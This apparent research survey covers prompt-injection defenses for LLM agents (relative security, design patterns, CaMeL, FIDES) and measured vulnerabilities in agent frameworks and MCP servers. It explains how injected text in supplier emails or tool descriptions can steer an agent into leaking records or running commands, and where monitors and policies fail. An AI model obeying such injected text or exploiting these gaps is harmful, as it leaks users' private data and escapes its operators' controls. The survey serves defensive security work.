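A model with separate slots for instructions and data would match the guarantee of a parameterized query only if it carried out just the instructions in the first slot, whatever text was in the second. Passing a large set of tests would not be enough, because the guarantee has to cover attacks that nobody has written yet.

It is hard even to define a guarantee that a model will keep instructions separate from data. A summary of an email has to depend on the email, so the data must affect the output. Some tasks also require an agent to follow instructions it finds in the data, as when a user asks it to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) considers strict separation too restrictive for many tasks, because agents are useful partly for acting on new information. It treats separation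 as an open research problem and asks whether anyone could build a capable model that provably maintains it.

Another approach is to define what the whole agent may reveal. The strictest definition, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider receives depends on the user's private data. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant, which violates noninterference whenever it answers a meeting request because its replies depend on the user's private calendar.

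Dongol's alternative, relative security, compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both have the same plan and the same monitor, a program that permits or blocks each tool call, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an injection reveals nothing about the private data that an outsider couldn't have learned by sending some message to the reference agent. For example, if any supplier may ask for the delivery date of its own order, an injection that gets that date reveals nothing extra, but one that gets a rival's prices is a leak.

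Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that a monitor achieves this if it withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them. The proof covers only agents with a fixed plan and injections that each cause a single tool call, and it fixes in advance when the model follows an injection. In the proof, the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their exact timing.

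Small changes to the rule can break it. If the agent reads the email and withdraws its tools a step later, an injected call can run before the tools are withdrawn. Approvals can also fail if the manager approves sending an email but not its exact recipient and text, because an injected call can use the approval before the planned reply does. In Dongol's example, approving the exact message prevents the leak unless the attacker can also time the agent's actions.

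The rule also keeps the wholesaler's agent secure only by making it useless for this job, because the agent has to reply after reading the email and by then has lost its email tool. The proof does not apply to the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each call after seeing the last result, because such an agent has no fixed plan for the reference agent to follow.

### Design patterns that limit an injection

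In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) accept that injections will sometimes fool the model, so they try to make those injections harmless. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current types of model can offer reliable safety guarantees, so their designs give up some flexibility.

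| Pattern | How it works | What an injection could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Cause a wrong choice among the permitted actions, if it is in the request itself |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
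| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles outside text only by reference, while a model without tools reads it | Corrupt the text behind the reference |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | Change the data that the program processes |
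| Context minimization | The framework removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the earlier step, such as the choice of database query |

The wholesaler could use map-reduce to collect invoices. One model would read each attachment and report only whether it was an invoice, and another would email the matching files to the accounts department. An attacker could write an attachment that tricks the first model into reporting it as an invoice, but they could also get a file emailed to accounts by sending an actual invoice.

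Having the agent plan before it reads retrieved text has become a common approach. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes designs in which the planning model receives only trusted instructions from the user.

### CaMeL and the supplier's email

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, published CaMeL in 2025. It follows the code-then-execute pattern and adds a record of where each piece of data came from. Suppose the purchasing manager asks the agent to find the order in the latest supplier email and reply with its status. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

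1. A planning model receives the manager's request and a list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an order number, looks up the order, drafts a reply and sends it to the supplier.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When it reaches the email, it passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and must return an order number in a specified format.
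3. The interpreter records the source of each value and who may read it. The number 4471 came from the supplier. The order record came from the company's database, and only the purchasing staff and the supplier on that order may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. The reply can go out only if its recipient may read everything that went into it.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to send a rival's order details instead. The planning model never receives the instruction, so it cannot add a tool call in response. The second model might follow the instruction and return the rival's order number. The program would then look up the wrong order, but the interpreter would block the reply because this supplier is not allowed to read that record.

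An injection could still affect the wording of a permitted reply, for example by making the draft confirm that the wholesaler accepts the delay when the manager has not decided. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same limit in an example where a malicious calendar entry can change an email's contents but not its recipient. Parameterized queries have a similar limit, since they prevent a surname from being run as SQL but don't check that the surname is correct.

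On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks that includes injection attempts, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a modest loss for an agent that handles suppliers' prices, but the average includes tasks that suit CaMeL badly. Writing the program in advance is hard if the right steps depend on what the supplier asks for.

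Someone also has to write the policies. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the guarantees of CaMeL and similar systems depend on rules specified beforehand, and asks where those rules should come from. The wholesaler might take them from a database that already records which supplier belongs to each order, but many companies' shared folders have no such record.

If the policy is too strict, the agent can ask the manager for permission, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) argues that researchers should judge such defenses by the agent's autonomy as well as by how many tasks it completes. An agent that finishes every task by asking the manager at each step would score well on task completion but save her little time.

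### Labels in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the model keep choosing its next step but uses labels to decide which steps the framework allows. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of permitted readers.

The labels combine by simple rules. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The permitted readers of a combined text are the people who may read all of its parts. If the manager and supplier A may read an order, and the manager and the accountant may read a price list, only the manager may read a draft that uses both:

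{manager, supplier A} ∩ {manager, accountant} = {manager}

FIDES can check two policies before a tool call. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if both the decision to call the tool and the values passed to it are trusted. The second allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is a permitted reader. The second policy would block sending the draft above to supplier A, regardless of what led the model to try to send it.

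Applied strictly, these rules would soon leave the purchasing agent unable to act, because everything the model produced after the supplier's email entered the prompt would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to other tools. A separate model without tools can answer questions about the email in a restricted format. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, far too little to contain an injected instruction, so a policy may allow it to influence a consequential action.

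In tests on AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every injection attack when it had appropriate policies. Attacks got through with the policy checks off, so hiding the text alone was not enough. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more with the o1 reasoning model. With the checks off, its extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3% compared with the basic agent.

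FIDES tracks direct data flows, but it does not stop an observer from inferring information from which tools the agent calls or in what order. Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so the guarantee does not cover a malicious description from a connected MCP server.

### Opt-in protection in Microsoft's Agent Framework

One major framework, Microsoft's Agent Framework, now includes this kind of protection but does not turn it on by default. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the protection, called FIDES, was available as an experimental feature from version 1.3.0. To use it, developers have to attach a security configuration to the agent and describe the limits on its tools. According to Microsoft's documentation as of June, FIDES worked only in the Python version, with a .NET version to follow.

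Most of the defaults are strict once a developer has opted in:

| Setting | Default after opting in |
|---|---|
| Policy checks | On |
| A call that breaks a policy | Blocked, with human approval as an option |
| Untrusted tool results | Hidden from the main model |
| Tool output with no label | Untrusted, but public |

Microsoft's announcement and documentation give different defaults for the last row. In the announcement, Microsoft describes output from an unlabeled tool as trusted and asks developers whether a stricter default would suit them. The documentation gives the default as untrusted. Under the looser rule, if a developer forgot to label the mail tool, the agent would treat every supplier's email as trusted.

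Both versions treat unlabeled output as public, so if the developer forgets to label the order database, the confidentiality check will not treat its records as private. The documentation says that a tool someone forgot to label "fails closed rather than open", but that is true only of the integrity check.

Microsoft suggests leaving FIDES out of prototypes, since labeling takes time and developers can add FIDES later. It also considers ordinary tool calls adequate when an agent has no powerful tools or reads only trusted sources. The advice about prototypes is risky because many Langflow demonstrations ended up on public servers with their original settings.

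There is a reasonable case for leaving the full system off, because a framework has no way to determine who may read order 4471, and wrong guesses would block legitimate replies. But the framework could block an agent from having both an inbox and an unrestricted email tool until the developer chooses a policy. The maintainer would not need to know the wholesaler's business to add this restriction.

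## How flaws reach downstream applications, and how many have been counted

When a maintainer leaves a protection off by default, as Microsoft does with FIDES, every application built on the framework starts without it. Applications also inherit flaws in the framework's code, and similar flaws appear in projects that share no code with it. Researchers' estimates of how many MCP servers have command injection, a flaw that lets an outsider run system commands, range from 0.18% to 43%.

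### Dependencies, copies and forks

Most applications run a lot of code that their developers did not choose. If the wholesaler's agent uses a library that reads invoices, and that library uses LangChain, then LangChain is installed too and becomes a dependency of the agent. A flaw in LangChain may then expose the agent, even if the wholesaler's developer has never heard of LangChain. The products in which OX Security found command execution inherited it this way from MCP's official kits.

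Maintainers can fix a flaw in a dependency once, and applications get the fix when they update the package. Copied code doesn't receive updates from the original, so a fix to MCP's example SQLite server would not have removed the SQL injection from any of its copies.

Templates may spread insecure settings too. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from MCP's public registry. Three settings accounted for most of the servers open to the network: accepting connections from any address, accepting requests from any website, and turning authentication off. Kraishan attributes this to templates and frameworks that make these settings the easiest choice. That is plausible, but developers who had trouble connecting to their own servers could also have arrived at the same settings independently.

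A fork is a copy of a whole project that someone else develops separately. Its maintainers have to notice each security fix in the original and add it to their own version. Dong and colleagues judged 36 agent projects from February 2026 to be similar to OpenClaw. They found only six of these among the 428 AI projects whose latest update was in March. The owners may already have abandoned some of the other 30, in which case nobody is adding OpenClaw's fixes to them. But some of the 36 may be imitations written from scratch rather than forks, with flaws of their own.

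### The same mistake in separate projects

A feature written from scratch can still have the flaws of earlier versions. Dong and colleagues call a flaw a variant if it works the same way as a known one but is in another project, or elsewhere in the same project, even if the code is different. To see how often this happens, they collected 688 open-source projects for building and running AI systems, including 373 for agents, and 597 reports of flaws disclosed since January 2024. Removing duplicates left 251 vulnerabilities in 18 projects, 232 of them with enough public detail to show how they worked.

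They grouped these 232 by what the software was doing and the type of flaw. The strongest patterns across projects were:

| Function | Flaw | Vulnerabilities | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving a model to other programs | Requests that use up memory or processing time | 16 | 4 |
| Controlling access | Ways around the permission checks | 13 | 4 |
| Fetching a web address | Server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider makes the server contact an address of their choice | 11 | 7 |
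| Loading a model | Unsafe deserialization | 9 | 5 |

LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, two tools for adapting models to new tasks, had the same deserialization flaw. In LLaMA-Factory, a user could supply the location of an adapter, a small file that modifies a model, and the tool loaded the file in a format that can run code (CVE-2025-53002). In ms-swift, the web page built a command that started another program, which then loaded the file. Because of this extra step, searching ms-swift for code that resembled LLaMA-Factory's would probably have missed the flaw.

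Variants of a flaw can also accumulate within a project. Dong and colleagues found more than 17 similar SQL injection vulnerabilities in the parts of LlamaIndex that connect to different databases.

InfraScope, a system of AI agents, looks for more variants by taking a known flaw and searching other projects for features that do the same job. In a test with eight known flaws and 20 projects, it reported 31 possible variants, 24 of which were real. This test and a separate one on OpenClaw together found over 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and maintainers had acknowledged 11 of them.

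This is better evidence of recurring mistakes than the table is, because the researchers used a flaw in one project to predict where they would find a flaw in another. It doesn't show how often variants occur, because the researchers chose projects with related features.

### Code written by AI assistants

Coding assistants can introduce flaws of their own. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes a test in which an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working solutions to 61% of tasks, but only 10.5% were secure. A general security reminder in the prompt did not help much. In another test the paper describes, over 20% of working solutions contained vulnerabilities that were not in the original code.

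Claude 4 Sonnet came out in May 2025, and coding models have improved greatly since then, so these rates probably do not apply to current tools. But a coding assistant that learned from LangChain examples predating the opt-in flags may still suggest the same outdated code to thousands of people, spreading the mistake further than a single developer could.

Reviewers may not catch every flaw in the code that AI assistants write. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) warns that agents can change security-sensitive files faster than people can review them. The evidence that flaws reach applications this way is weaker than the evidence for the other routes, because tests of assistants measure the code they write and do not track whether it reaches deployed applications.

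### How long fixes take to arrive

Before a fix protects the wholesaler's agent, the framework's maintainers have to release it, any library in between has to allow the new version, and the wholesaler's developer has to install it and restart the agent. Each step can delay the fix.

*Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, a 2025 study from Fudan University by Shen, Dai and colleagues, covers 221 vulnerabilities in 50 popular agent projects, including LangChain, LlamaIndex and Langflow. When maintainers acted on a vulnerability, they took a median of 11 days, a mean of 30 and a maximum of 209. They had not acted on 62 of the vulnerabilities (28.1%) by the time of the study.

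Of the 159 vulnerabilities that maintainers tried to address, 43 were still exploitable afterward, and another 12 could be exploited if users misconfigured the software. In 24 of the 43, the maintainers had added a filter that attackers could bypass. In another 17, they had only issued a warning or moved the code to an experimental package, as LangChain did with PALChain.

About a fifth of the affected packages in the GitHub advisories that Shifat and colleagues studied also had no fix when the team collected the data. The share was similar for Python and JavaScript packages, but 10 of the 22 entries for the Go language had no fix.

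Many public services lack fixes that are already available. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find services that appeared to run software from 21 AI projects. Of the 63,243 that responded, 28,870 (45.6%) had a version with at least one known flaw that an outsider could exploit remotely.

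Ollama (which runs models), Open WebUI (a chat interface) and Dify (a visual builder) together accounted for 91.6% of the vulnerable services, so the overall rate is weak evidence about agent libraries. A version number also doesn't show whether a login or another setting would have blocked the attack, or how late the developer was in updating.

### Fixes that scanners miss

Many companies learn about fixes from a dependency scanner, which compares the packages in an application with a database of security advisories. If an application uses version 1.2.4 of LangChain's core library, and an advisory lists a flaw fixed in 1.2.5, the scanner raises an alert. This kind of scanner does not examine the code itself, so it misses any flaw that has no published advisory.

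Cloudflare decided not to issue CVEs for its Workers runtime, the software that runs customers' programs on its network, even though it had confirmed two critical findings from Check Point's audit. There is a reasonable case for this, since Cloudflare updates its own servers and customers of the hosted service have nothing to install. But Cloudflare also publishes the runtime as open-source software, and a company that runs its own copy needs to know when to update. Without an advisory, its scanner would give the same result for a vulnerable version as for a fixed one.

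Other maintainers also sometimes fix flaws without publishing them in a vulnerability database, so Shen and colleagues searched public bug reports as well as CVEs and advisories. Scanners miss these unpublished flaws, as do researchers who count only CVEs, but attackers can still find them by comparing the old and new open-source code.

### Studies of published vulnerabilities

Four groups of researchers have classified published vulnerabilities in AI software:

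| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 529 vulnerabilities in 77 AI projects, from late 2022 onward | Two researchers labeled each one, and a third settled disagreements | 431 (81.5%) were traditional and 98 were specific to language models |
| Shifat and colleagues | 295 GitHub advisories that mentioned AI terms, January 2025 to January 2026 | They counted weakness classes in all 295 and classified 100 by hand | No new class of coding flaw |
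| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 records for 230 AI components | Five researchers reviewed the records by hand | 116 were related to language models, and 41 of these needed a model for the attack |
| Shen and colleagues | 221 vulnerabilities in the 50 agent projects with the most GitHub stars | They labeled the type, cause and response by hand | 82 (37.1%) were specific to agents |

The percentages differ partly because the researchers defined AI-specific vulnerabilities differently. Wang and colleagues included flaws in handling model files, datasets and prompt templates, and 28 of their 98 cases were unsafe deserialization during model loading. An attacker can exploit such a flaw without the model producing any output, so Ma and colleagues would not have included it in their count of 41.

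Narrower counts are easier to compare. Software failed to check a model's output properly in 24 of Wang and colleagues' 529 vulnerabilities (4.5%). The 41 cases that Ma and colleagues found are 1.4% of their 2,888 records, and they cite another dataset in which an attack needed a model in only 11 of 1,229 cases (0.9%).

The Fudan figure is still much higher. In 52 of the 221 vulnerabilities, or 23.5%, the software passed a model's output to a tool without proper checks. The figure is probably higher because Shen and colleagues studied only agent projects, where models routinely call tools. Wang and colleagues' sample also covered training software, databases and logging systems. Agent frameworks accounted for only 41 of its 529 vulnerabilities.

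All four studies found many familiar flaws. The two largest groups in Wang and colleagues' data were path traversal (121 cases), in which an outsider reaches files outside the intended folder, and injection (91 cases). Shen and colleagues found code injection most often, followed by path traversal and faulty login or permission checks. Flaws that depend on a model are a small minority, but they tend to be serious. Ma and colleagues report that 51.2% of their 41 cases were rated critical.

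Shifat and colleagues found no new weakness class, but the advisory labels were unlikely to reveal one because people who file advisories choose from MITRE's existing list. The hand classification used a separate list of AI risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Of the 100 advisories, 37 fitted more than one risk, for example when a prompt injection led to a tool with excessive permissions. The code usually had a familiar type of flaw, even when attackers could reach it in a new way.

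The studies also share a source of bias. Wang and colleagues got 348 of their 529 vulnerabilities from huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software, and Ma and colleagues chose their 230 components from huntr's list. People search the projects on huntr for flaws more than they search others, so having more known flaws does not mean that these projects are less secure. The studies' agreement that most flaws are conventional is also weaker evidence than it would be with independent samples.

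### Audits of MCP servers

Counts of published vulnerabilities include only flaws that someone has found and reported. Audits avoid part of this problem by testing a selected group of servers, but their results depend heavily on which servers and which test they use.

Equixly, which sells security testing, assessed some of the most popular MCP servers over about a month. Its *MCP Servers* (2025) reports command injection in 43% of the servers tested, SSRF in 30%, path traversal in 22% and other problems in 5%, but does not give the number of servers. The four figures add up to exactly 100%, which would be an odd coincidence if they were shares of servers, since a server can have several flaws or none. They may instead be shares of the flaws found, in which case the proportion of servers with command injection is unknown.

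Three audits from 2026 examined servers in different ways. *MCP Server Security Audit 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) scanned the tool descriptions of 33 servers that run on the user's computer. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) sent test requests to 414 servers on the public internet. Kraishan's registry census covered the most servers but looked only at their code.

| Audit | Servers | Method | Initial result | After checking |
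|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equixly | Not given | Security assessment | Command injection in 43% | Not given |
| Cankurt | 33 | Pattern matching on tool descriptions | 27 detections in 10 servers | 6 genuine concerns |
| Padilla | 414 | Live tests | Command injection findings on 38 servers (9.2%) | 68 advisories for flaws of all types |
| Kraishan | 14,353 | Pattern matching on source code | Command injection in 152 servers (1.06%) | About 0.18% |

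**Unconfirmed scanner hits.** Cankurt judged 21 of the 27 detections, or about 78%, to be false alarms. Eight were supposed prompt injections that only told the model to call one tool before another. Ten concerned normal functions of browser tools, such as taking screenshots. The scanner flagged one of those tools because its description mentioned scripts, although the tool removes them. Classifying the detections was partly a matter of judgment, and Cankurt lists one database tool as a false alarm in one place and a genuine concern in another. The 78% comes from one scanner on a small set of servers, so other scanners may do better or worse.

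Kraishan measured the scanner's accuracy and used it to correct the results. Only seven of 42 command injection findings checked by hand were real. Applying that proportion to all 152 servers gives the corrected rate:

(152 ÷ 14,353) × (7 ÷ 42) ≈ 0.18%

This is about 25 servers. The same scanner was right about 39 of 42 findings of dependencies without a fixed version, so its raw rates for different flaws are not comparable. Kraishan treats the corrected rates as lower bounds because they do not account for flaws the scanner missed. One person did all the labeling, which adds some uncertainty.

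Padilla's 38 servers were also not all confirmed to be vulnerable. His tool accepted several kinds of evidence of command injection, including a response that repeated the test input, which a harmless server might also send. He reviewed the stronger findings by hand before filing the 68 advisories, 19 of which were public when he wrote the paper. One of the public advisories describes a SQL injection flaw in a document search tool, and the tool's maintainer has since fixed the flaw.

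The surveys sampled different kinds of servers. The median server in Kraishan's census had one star on GitHub, whereas Equixly chose popular servers. Popularity alone probably doesn't explain the difference in their results. Before correcting for false alarms, Kraishan found high-severity problems in 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers, compared with 11.1% overall. Padilla's sample covered only servers that were online when he looked, and of the 464 he confirmed on July 21, 193 were gone three days later.

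Padilla reports that 91.8% of the servers he tested lacked OAuth and later calls these servers "unauthenticated", but some servers without OAuth required an API key or another kind of token. In the one scan that recorded whether credentials were needed, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without them. Unauthenticated access is still a serious problem, but it is much less common than a lack of OAuth.

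Secondhand summaries can obscure the difference between risky operations and exploitable flaws. Kumar (2026), in *MCP Security Statistics 2026*, says scans repeatedly find that 30% to 82% of public MCP servers have exploitable flaws. The 82% comes from a study by the security company Endor Labs. According to Kumar, that study found that 82% of 2,614 servers use file operations "prone to path traversal". A server can use such an operation safely if it checks the file name first.

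Equixly sells security tests, and Kumar's article advertises a course in MCP security. Several of the other high rates he lists also come from security companies. Their findings may be right, but companies that sell protection benefit from alarming numbers and have less reason to publish checks that would lower them. Academic studies tend to report lower rates. Kraishan cites one by Hasan and colleagues, which found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 servers.

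The audits agree more closely on which problems are common. After correction, Kraishan estimates that 6.8% of servers were unsafely exposed to the network, far more than had command injection. Backslash Security, which also audited MCP servers, likewise ranks command execution second and warns that other servers accepted connections from anyone on the same local network.

Kraishan and Cankurt disagree more about malicious tool descriptions. Kraishan's scanner found none, while Cankurt cites a rate of 5.5% from Hasan and colleagues. Kraishan's result rules out only obvious cases, because a pattern scanner can miss instructions written in an unusual way.

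### Why CVE counts do not measure risk

CVEs for MCP servers are difficult to count because "MCP" also stands for other things, so a keyword search returns many unrelated records. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 CVE records and kept the 24 that concerned the protocol. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) started with 116 and kept 35 about open-source servers. Adding advisories and bug reports from GitHub brought its total to 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers.

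A product can have many CVEs but few vulnerable live services. Wang and colleagues' data include AnythingLLM and RAGFlow, two products for building assistants that answer questions from documents. AnythingLLM had nearly 50 remotely exploitable CVEs, but only about 50 of its 1,344 live services ran a vulnerable version. RAGFlow had 12 such CVEs, yet 1,288 of its 1,535 live services were vulnerable. The researchers may have misidentified some versions, but probably not enough to explain such a large difference.

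The total also depends on how people group flaws when they report them. Someone could report LlamaIndex's 17 similar SQL injections as 17 flaws or as one flaw with several locations. That choice wouldn't change the danger to an application, which depends on the databases it uses.

AI-assisted searches are adding CVEs for software with few users. According to Padilla, *VIPER-MCP* (2026) searched 39,884 GitHub repositories using automated code analysis and a language model that helped generate exploits. The resulting CVEs include flaws in small servers for tasks such as editing PDFs or controlling a single programming tool. These reports are useful to the people who run those servers, but each counts as much toward the annual CVE total as a flaw in LangChain. The total does not include Cloudflare's two critical findings.

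## Whether the framework or the developer was responsible

A CVE identifies the product that needs a fix, but that product is not always the main reason an application was exposed. Langflow's automatic login signed strangers in as administrators, but the wholesaler's purchasing manager could have turned it off or kept her server off the internet. One way to separate the effect of the framework's default from that of the developer's skill is to imagine changing only one of them. If a safer default would have protected most applications built by the same people, the framework was the main cause. Lack of skill was the main cause if developers with ordinary training would have been safe under the old default.

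### Four tests

Nobody can rerun the past with different defaults, so the evidence has to come from indirect tests:

| Test | What would point to the framework | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The maintainers' fix protected every application that installed it | Maintainers can also guard against mistakes that developers make |
| Repetition | Unrelated teams using the framework had the same flaw | Similar features can lead to the same flaw without any shared code |
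| Exposure | Fewer applications were exposed after the default changed | Old installations often keep the old setting |
| Expertise | Experts, including the maintainers, made the same mistake | Experts are sometimes careless too |

The exposure test is the most direct because the default changes while the developers stay much the same. But exposure may fall slowly even when the default was the cause, as happened with MongoDB's old installations.

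The repetition test is the easiest to misread. A researcher who searches for applications with a particular flaw may find a dozen whether half of all developers made the mistake or only one in a thousand did. Dong and colleagues found that unrelated projects can also share a flaw because they all had to build the same feature. Repetition is stronger evidence against a framework when somebody has also counted the teams that avoided the flaw.

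### Eight cases

The table omits the exposure test because nobody appears to have published suitable figures for any of these cases.

| Case | Repair | Repetition | Expertise | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain's code-running chains | In the framework, through safer components and later opt-in flags | 14 of 24 applications using such functions in LangChain and two similar libraries were exploitable | The maintainers' own filters failed repeatedly | **Mainly framework** until 2024, because the model's code ran by default. **Shared** since the flags |
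| LangChain's serialization flaw | In the framework | No count of affected applications | The Python and JavaScript versions had the same omission | **Mainly framework**, because ordinary features could trigger it |
| LangGraph's filter flaw | In the framework | No count of affected applications | The search code for two databases had the same mistake | **Mainly framework**, although a developer had to expose the search |
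| Langflow's automatic login | In the framework | Thousands of servers were online, but nobody knows how many used the default | The maintainers added a login check that automatic login defeated | **Mainly framework**, because a new server was open until someone changed it |
| MCP's local commands | In each product | 12 products received CVEs | Two teams hid the option on their web page but left it working on the server | **Shared**, because the products let outsiders choose a command and the official kits ran it |
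| MCP's optional authorization | On each server | Many servers had no login, but some were open on purpose | Little evidence | **Undetermined**, because scans rarely reveal what the operator intended |
| Malicious skills on ClawHub | In the marketplace | Other marketplaces also accepted malicious entries | Mostly irrelevant, because the people installing skills were users | **Shared**, because weak review and broad permissions helped, but some users ran the malware themselves |
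| Coding agents in default workflows | In the agents and in the companies' own workflows | Agents from three companies had related weaknesses | The companies' own repositories were vulnerable | **Mainly framework**, because the people who knew the products best were exposed |

Developers who noticed the danger in LangChain's code-running agents could not fix it for everyone else. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* describes three attempts to repair the agents, all of which a bot on the project's issue tracker closed without a resolution. LangChain eventually deprecated the agents, telling developers to stop using them.

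IBM treated Langflow's automatic login as a defect in the product rather than a misconfiguration, even though operators could already turn it off. IBM's bulletin classifies the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function and lists no workaround besides upgrading.

Responsibility in the LangGraph case is harder to assign than its label suggests, because a cautious developer would have hard-coded the names of the search fields and let the user supply only the values. But GitHub's engineers had made a similar mistake with Rails, and the dangerous steps in LangGraph were hidden from the developer.

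The evidence is mixed for MCP's local commands. The flaw appeared in many unrelated products, but SecurityWeek reports that GitHub's own installation was an exception in OX Security's tests, so a capable team could avoid the problem without any change to the official kits. OX did not publish how many of the products it tested were safe, so GitHub's could be a rare exception or one of many.

OX Security also tested marketplaces that list MCP servers, and says that nine of the 11 it tried accepted a malicious test entry. ClawHub's weak review was evidently not unusual, although a marketplace that accepts a malicious entry may still remove it before many people install it.

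None of the eight cases is mainly the developer's fault, but that result was likely because framework flaws get CVEs and public advisories, while mistakes in one company's private agent usually get neither. The studies do include some developer mistakes, such as the two applications in Liu and colleagues' sample that ran with full administrator rights.

### Servers without a login

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, give the best evidence on MCP's optional authorization. They collected 28,715 possible servers from FOFA and Shodan, then contacted each one to confirm that it used MCP. Of the 7,973 that did:

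- 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools with no authentication.
- 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.
- 2,312 (29%) used a fixed token or an API key.

The researchers then examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations that did not appear to hold sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses and phone numbers. The company had meant it for internal use and had mistakenly left off the login (CVE-2025-61510).

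That is a developer's mistake by any ordinary standard. A kit that required a login to start a network server would probably have caught it, but would also have annoyed people running harmless demonstrations. Unless we know how many of the 3,233 servers were open by accident, it is hard to say whether preventing such mistakes matters more than sparing those people the annoyance.

Adding a login did not make servers safe either. Zhou and colleagues found 325 flaws in the 119 servers using OAuth that they could fully test, with at least one in every server. In 96.6% of the servers, there were flaws in dynamic client registration, which lets a new application sign itself up with the authorization server. Because nearly every team got the same step wrong, a difficult standard is a better explanation than a lack of individual skill. The researchers suggest that rapid changes in MCP's rules may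 have contributed. However, the sample was small and selective, since testing required automatic registration and excluded services with strict company access controls.

Other mistakes are harder to blame on MCP. Padilla found that the fixed tokens on servers in his advisories were often predictable or blank. MCP's maintainers can require a token, but a server's developer still has to choose one that strangers cannot guess.

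### What happened after defaults changed

LangChain's opt-in flags could show whether a safer default changes what developers do. Yurtsev wrote in *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl* that requiring opt-in should make it obvious that some agents depend on a tool that runs Python. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often public code sets `allow_dangerous_code` or the related flags to `True`.

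Such a count would be easy to misinterpret. The agent will not start without the flag, so almost every working program that uses the agent will set it, including programs that run the code in a secure sandbox. Repeating Liu and colleagues' attacks on applications written after the flags were introduced would be more useful. A much lower success rate would suggest that the flags had made developers more careful or had discouraged careless ones from using the agents.

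A flag can also fail as a safeguard if someone else enables it before the developer sees it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27966* (2026), Langflow's component for asking questions about CSV files had `allow_dangerous_code` permanently set to `True`, so a prompt injection could run commands on the server. LangChain's maintainers had wanted each developer to decide whether to allow this, but Langflow's maintainers decided for all their users. If the purchasing manager had added this component to her flow, she would have had no reason to know the flag existed.

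The closest evidence on how people treat such flags comes from websites for sharing AI models. Some models include Python code that must run when they load, and a popular library runs it if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found 36,697 collections of model files with custom code on Hugging Face, the largest of these sites. That is under 2% of the roughly 2.1 million models there, but the paper's example of a model loaded with the flag is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models.

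Siddiq and colleagues also read more than 600 developer discussions about running this code and found persistent confusion about what the flag permits. Developers repeatedly complained that loading failed because a higher-level function had not passed the flag along. These developers saw the flag as another setting they had to get working. The study did not measure how often people set it.

Agreeing once to run a publisher's code can also expose the user to code that the publisher adds later. Siddiq and colleagues describe how someone who hijacks a trusted account could add malicious code to a model that people already use. Their malware scan mostly matched file formats and checks for virtual machines, not clear evidence of attacks. Most people who set the flag probably come to no harm, which may encourage them to set it again without checking the code.

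The evidence on exposure is no better. Langflow did not turn off automatic login until October 2026, and a useful comparison would need counts of open servers by version from before and after that release. MCP's official development kits added protection against malicious web pages in late 2025 and 2026, but that mainly affects servers on people's own computers, which internet scans cannot detect.

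Every Model Context Protocol (MCP) server in Knostic's 2025 hand check listed its tools without a login, while only a minority in the 2026 scans by Zhou and colleagues and Padilla were open to anyone. The three teams found their servers in different ways and did not all test the same thing, so this difference may not mean that servers became more secure. A changed default cannot explain it, because authorization remained optional in the protocol throughout.

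### What maintainers ask of developers

In its security policy, LangChain gives developers most of the responsibility for containing an agent. It advises them to limit the agent's permissions, expect the model to misuse whatever access it has, and combine several protections. For example, they should assume the model may delete data if its database account allows deletion. LangChain recommends read-only accounts and sandboxes, which would be sensible precautions for the wholesaler's order lookup.

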